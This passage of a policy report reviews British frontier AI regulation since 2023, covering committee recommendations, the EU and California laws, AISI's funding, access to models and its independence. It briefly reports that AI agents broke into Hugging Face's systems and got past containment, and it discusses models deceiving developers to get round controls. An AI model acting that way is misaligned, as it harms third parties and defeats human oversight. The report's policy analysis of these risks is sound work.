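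The two descriptions can both be right, because inspecting a company is one way to learn about an incident. The power's scope would depend on the regulations ministers wrote under it. On the broad reading, it would be the closest Britain has come to the information and testing powers in the 2023 briefing. But the power depends on a link to essential services, so it would probably exclude a model that people used only for recruitment or as a companion. Smith also objected, reasonably, that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament about a day to examine it.

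### Two committees ask for more

On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026). The report called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. Most of its evidence concerned harms that already happen, such as software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, or flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

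The Joint Committee on Human Rights thought that existing law was patchy and that no single body coordinated the regulators. It especially criticised how companies share out responsibility. Developers can pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot or prevent faults. The institute had made the same complaint in 2023. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations include a duty of due diligence on both developers and users, and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The committee also proposed prior approval for high-risk activities, which is closer to medicines licensing than anything in the October 2023 briefing.

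Peers separately asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

In November a Commons committee chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne turned to the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

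1. no definition of acceptable harms or thresholds of risk
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside the company before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
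8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

About half of these gaps repeat what the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for three years earlier: access to information, independent checks, evidence before deployment, reports of harm afterwards, and liability. The others reflect how the debate has changed. The summer's agents had got through the fourth gap. The seventh concerns the power to stop a release, a power that *Safe before sale* had recommended. The eighth concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall.

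The committee did not think one law would be enough and wanted targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Its recommendations, like those of the human rights committee, are official but not binding. They show that MPs and peers from several parties now accept much of the institute's diagnosis, although ministers had accepted much less of it.

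### Europe and California

Two other governments have passed laws aimed at the developers of general-purpose models. The EU AI Act's duties on these companies took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act allowed the European Commission to enforce them from 2 August 2026 and gave companies until August 2027 to bring older models into line. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but it kept the starting date for general-purpose models.

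California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It is weaker than a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required yearly independent audits. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal a state law.

The table compares the powers that the institute wanted with the law in all three places, and gives the two foreign laws as enacted.

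| Power requested in 2023 | UK | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions and penalties before harm occurs | None specific to frontier developers | Yes. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks; fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Partly. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it; penalties reach $1m per violation |
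| Right to demand information | None specific to frontier developers | Yes. The Commission can demand documents and access to a model | Partly. Companies owe set reports, but officials have no general right to demand more |
| Independent audit before deployment | No | Partly. Developers must test their most capable models, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate them | No. Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
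| Monitoring after release | No. The government proposed incident powers in October 2026 | Yes. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents | Yes. Developers must report critical safety incidents |
| Liability and redress | General law only | Not in the model duties. A separate directive extends product liability to software | No new right for people harmed by a model |

AI companies in the UK are still subject to the law. The data protection regulator, for instance, can investigate a developer that misuses personal data. But the UK has no legal power over developers that is based on the risks their models pose.

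The EU comes closest to the institute's list and goes beyond it in one respect, since the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Its weakness is how it decides which models to regulate most strictly. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, and California sets its threshold at 10²⁶. As developers get more capability from the same computing, these thresholds will cover fewer of the models that matter, unless officials revise them. The European rule is more flexible than California's because the Commission can also designate models below its threshold.

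Incident reporting is the measure both laws most clearly took from older industries, but neither law was designed for near misses. California normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another company's computers during a test might not meet either definition.

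The EU requires reports of serious incidents "without undue delay", including deaths, serious damage to property and major disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of between two and fifteen days and covers serious cyber security breaches, so it would fit the summer's events better. If the British amendment leads to compulsory reporting of near misses, it could go further than either law. Aviation is the obvious precedent because airlines and pilots already have to report dangerous events in which nobody was hurt.

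There has been much less progress on redress. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for a defective AI system without proving that the maker was negligent. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and only certain losses, such as injury, damage to property and lost data. Someone whom a recruitment program had unfairly rejected would have to seek redress another way. In California, only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties from a developer, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation. None of the three has created anything like the free financial ombudsman that Smakman and Davies recommended, or held named executives responsible for AI the way banking rules hold senior managers responsible.

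### The case for and against a British law

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the government's main argument to the BBC on 6 December 2026, when he said that a legal step might leave Britain unable to use the most advanced models. He also opposed making independent tests before release a legal duty, and said that no single country could pass such a law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

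This argument is stronger because most developers of the leading models are American or Chinese, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself acknowledged puts them beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Reynolds said that it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026). He preferred to rely on sector regulators (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). These regulators know their industries, and a hospital's use of AI raises different problems from a bank's.

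Narayan has made a subtler case against relying on legislation alone. In his October speech he recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. Change began in 1833, when it appointed four factory inspectors. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but also wanted to build scientific and technical expertise. His history is accurate, and the institute would agree that a law needs people to enforce it. But the example also supports the case for legislation, because an act of Parliament created the inspectors and gave them the right to enter mills and enforce the rules. AISI's specialists have expertise but no right of entry.

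The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly replied that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when AISI and the company disagree about safety. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but no law specific to frontier AI would let him stop a company that ignored him.

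Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Other sectors work this way. For example, an American drug company needs British approval to sell a medicine in Britain, wherever its laboratories are. SB 53, which a single American state passed, also seems to contradict Reynolds's claim that no one country could pass such a law. But he is partly right, because companies have more reason to accept rules from California, which is home to several of the leading developers, and from the EU, which has a far bigger market than Britain.

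There is some evidence on how much a law might reduce access to AI models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must explain its 7%. The further four percentage points in the EU may partly reflect the AI Act, but also its privacy and competition rules. The figures also combine short delays with models that were never released. They suggest that a law would reduce access somewhat, but that most models would still be released.

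The risk to access also depends on what the law requires. Companies already prepare safety frameworks and incident reports for California and the EU, so a duty to send the same documents to the British government would give them little reason to leave Britain. Compulsory testing before every release would give them more reason, and a power to block releases would give them even more. Reynolds's objection is therefore much stronger against the most demanding proposals on the committees' lists than against the mildest, and he has not explained why Britain should go without the mildest ones.

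In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan told a committee that Britain would benefit from AI only if people adopted it with trust, which was also the premise of the 2023 briefing. Ministers and their critics agree on this but disagree about whether trust requires binding rules, and the government may not have settled that question internally. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

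Open-weight models remain the hardest problem for any national law, because once a developer abroad has published a model, British users can download copies that no regulator can withdraw. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly release models this way, and it opened a call for evidence on a global convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Narayan also cited open models as a reason Britain could not act as "an isolated island".

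## Funding, independence and expert evidence since 2023

Much of what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted in 2023 could be done without new powers over companies, including giving public bodies stable funding, some independence from ministers and industry, and their own sources of expert evidence. Ministers have made the most progress on funding, but they have spent far more on testing AI models than on helping regulators deal with AI.

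### AISI and its change of name

The government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into AISI at the Bletchley summit. The new body was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes itself on its website as a research organisation. It tests leading AI systems before companies release them, advises British and allied policymakers, and looks for ways to make AI safer, partly through more than £15m in grants. It also publishes Inspect, a free tool for testing models, which several other countries' institutes use.

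AISI began with a broad remit. In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), ministers said it would explore everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control. A week later, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative in preparing the summit, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he counted bias as a safety risk (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

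Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, narrowed the AI Safety Institute's remit in February 2025 when he renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the new name better reflected risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A statement to Parliament announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The government also said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

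This took AISI further from what the Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted, since its main complaint about the Bletchley summit was that it neglected harms already happening. There is a case for specialising, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon takes secret knowledge that other bodies lack. But specialising leaves discrimination and similar harms to the existing regulators, who have received much less money for AI.

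### Who got the money

In its accounts for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) included £240m for AISI in a research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60m a year. Of the seven regulators in the October 2023 briefing, only the Office of Rail and Road (£36m) had a smaller budget, and the largest budget was £154m. AISI's average is also slightly below the Taskforce's £67m a year, even before adjusting for inflation.

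HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120m in October, without giving a period. If spread over the same four years, this would raise AISI's budget to about £90m a year, which is what the Office for Nuclear Regulation had in 2022. A four-year budget also partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute's objection that the Taskforce's money was a one-off, although a later government could still cut the budget.

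DSIT put AISI's technical staff at just over 100. The smallest regulator in the briefing had 336 employees, but that figure included non-technical staff, so the gap is probably narrower than it looks. AISI also deals with only a few developers and has no premises to inspect.

In February 2024 the government announced £10m to help all existing regulators prepare for AI. That is a twelfth of AISI's latest funding increase, and equal to about 1.3% of the combined annual budgets of the seven regulators in the briefing. The Commons science committee called the £10m "clearly insufficient", particularly compared with the British revenues of leading AI developers, according to Wired-Gov.

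DSIT's accounts also record £8.9m for regulators from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which was for making regulation friendlier to innovation. The fund was not reserved for AI, as the office behind it works on space, drones and engineering biology as well as AI in healthcare. The funding imbalance between AISI and the regulators weakens the government's case against an AI law, since Reynolds relies on sector regulators to handle the risks.

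### More growth goals for regulators

Smakman and Davies warned in "New rules?" that secondary objectives can get in the way of safety, but ministers have kept adding them. In December 2024, less than two months after "New rules?" appeared, ministers wrote to several of the main regulators asking for ideas to promote growth. The following month, the government accepted a recommendation in Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* that regulators should report every year on how they have enabled innovation and growth driven by AI.

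Parliament went further with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. It requires the data protection regulator to have regard to innovation and competition as well as its main objective of protecting personal data. This matters for AI because the regulator is one of the few British bodies that can already investigate a model's developer.

The government's reason is that Britain needs the growth. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote in DSIT's accounts that the economy could not grow stronger without science and technology at the forefront. The department said its Regulatory Innovation Office had "cut red tape" for companies working on new technologies, and expected the data Act to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

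Some of this could also help the public, for example if a hospital gets a useful diagnostic tool sooner. A duty to "have regard" to innovation is also fairly weak, because a regulator can consider innovation and still penalise a company. There is no good evidence yet that the new duty has softened enforcement. But ministers have rejected the advice in "New rules?".

### How AISI gets to see a model

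AISI depends on agreements with companies. At Bletchley, nine leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release. Clifford told MPs that companies should not do all the testing themselves because they do not know enough about the most extreme biological and cyber threats. He added that competition gives them a reason to hurry, since every month of testing delays a product's release.

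He also said that if the public will use a model through a chatbot, officials should at least be able to test it that way. If customers will be able to train it further on their own data, officials need to try that too, and if anyone will be able to download it, officials need the full model. The agreements gave AISI "logging-free access", which meant that companies would not use its prompts in any future version of a model, because AISI's questions about weapons might teach the model something dangerous.

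In May 2024 the Commons science committee was concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release. The committee did not establish which companies, if any, had refused, but it asked the next government to find out and name them. Some participants at the Bletchley summit had already suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law.

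AISI's access to models later improved. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and had agreements with the major developers. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

In September the arrangement broke down for a time. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the White House had asked the companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House reversed its position after 17 days, which Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security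 as White House reverses ban*, called a big win for Britain. The Cabinet Office confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models.

A British legal right to demand access might not have prevented this, because a company that had to choose between the two governments could have obeyed Washington and delayed its British launch. The right would still have changed the negotiations, since the company would have lost British customers during the delay. AISI can currently only ask for access, and in November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still offering its services to companies rather than requiring them to accept tests.

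Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should prepare in case it cannot count on early access to models. They suggest that AISI help set requirements for private British firms that test AI, especially AI for use in critical infrastructure, and that the national accreditation service certify firms that meet them. This would spread expertise and give AISI a role that the US government could not suspend. But private testers would also need access to models, and they would have even less leverage over a large American developer than the British government has.

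### Independence from ministers and companies

The Ada Lovelace Institute had wanted an AI body modelled on the Climate Change Committee (CCC). Unlike the CCC, AISI has no statute of its own and answers to ministers. In November 2024 Kyle promised to turn it into an arm's-length body, which would have given it some independence from the government.

In July 2026 Burnham broke up DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, closer to the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office also houses an AI Taskforce whose job includes using AI to boost growth and spreading it through public services, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Some people do both kinds of work. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, a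 job that included economic growth. She then became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Parliament has struggled to question AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The delay may just have been poor administration, but the CCC has a legal duty to report to Parliament every year, so MPs hear from it without having to arrange a meeting.

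Being close to government has some advantages. In November AISI warned Burnham in a letter that current safety methods had "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham repeated its concerns to a committee of senior MPs that day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI was evidently willing to give him bad news. But Burnham asked it to publish the letter, and another prime minister could have kept similar advice private.

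Burnham also said that AISI would publish details of new international safety standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. "New rules?" had recommended that regulators or other independent bodies, not companies, decide how to measure safety. If other governments adopt the standards, that would be real progress towards this goal, but AISI lacks the protection from ministers that the recommendation assumed.

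Independence from industry is a separate problem. AISI relies on developers' goodwill for early access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them. The October funding package also included a new biosecurity laboratory with £100m of public money and up to £200m in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said Clifford had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. ARIA is a different body from AISI, but it funds AI research, and Clifford had helped shape the government's relationship with these companies from the start.

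### Two international bodies for evidence

Bletchley also produced an international review of the science, now called the International AI Safety Report. DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. Clifford told MPs that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea, though he was cautious about the comparison. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

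The United Nations General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and it deals only with civilian AI. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | CCC |
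|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The UK chose the chair, who leads the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | UK and devolved ministers |
| Who approves the text | The chair and writers | The panel | The committee |
| Disciplines | Mainly AI research, with some economics, social science and security | AI research and other fields affected by AI | Climate science, economics, technology, business and others |
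| Does it judge policy? | No. It reviews evidence on risks and safeguards | No. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Yes, every year |

Neither AI body requires governments to approve its reports line by line, the feature of the IPCC that the Ada Lovelace Institute disliked most. But governments can more easily ignore a report they never agreed to. The institute had also wanted social scientists involved, and the Safety Report's senior advisers have included the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The October briefing had cited Nelson's criticism of the summit.

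Neither body tells the government whether its policies are working, the role the institute most admired in the CCC. The CCC is not fully independent of ministers either, since they appoint its members and fund it, but by law it must publish its assessments and ministers must respond. No British body has that role for AI. Select committees do some of it, but they cover many other subjects and their membership changes after each election.

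### Responding to incidents

Narayan answered a March 2026 parliamentary question about how AISI received systematic information on AI incidents in critical infrastructure. He described AISI's work with developers on measuring models' abilities and reducing risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that summer, Onwurah asked him what reporting rules applied and whether they were adequate.

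In September, Narayan announced a team to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The team was still at an early stage in October, when the Cabinet Office said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were looking at how to respond to such incidents. The Cabinet Office warned that these incidents could move faster and spread further than the emergencies governments usually plan for, and that Britain would have to develop new expertise to deal with them.

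After a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, although investigators had not finished their work. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Burnham promised only to review whether the new rules should apply to government services.

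Ministers have not decided who would investigate an incident caused by an AI agent. AISI has the expertise, but it reported incidents of its own in 2026 and could not credibly investigate itself. Aviation again offers a model. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch is part of the Department for Transport, but the law gives its inspectors the power to collect evidence and protects their independence. A similar unit for AI could stay inside government, but Parliament would have to give it the same power and protection.
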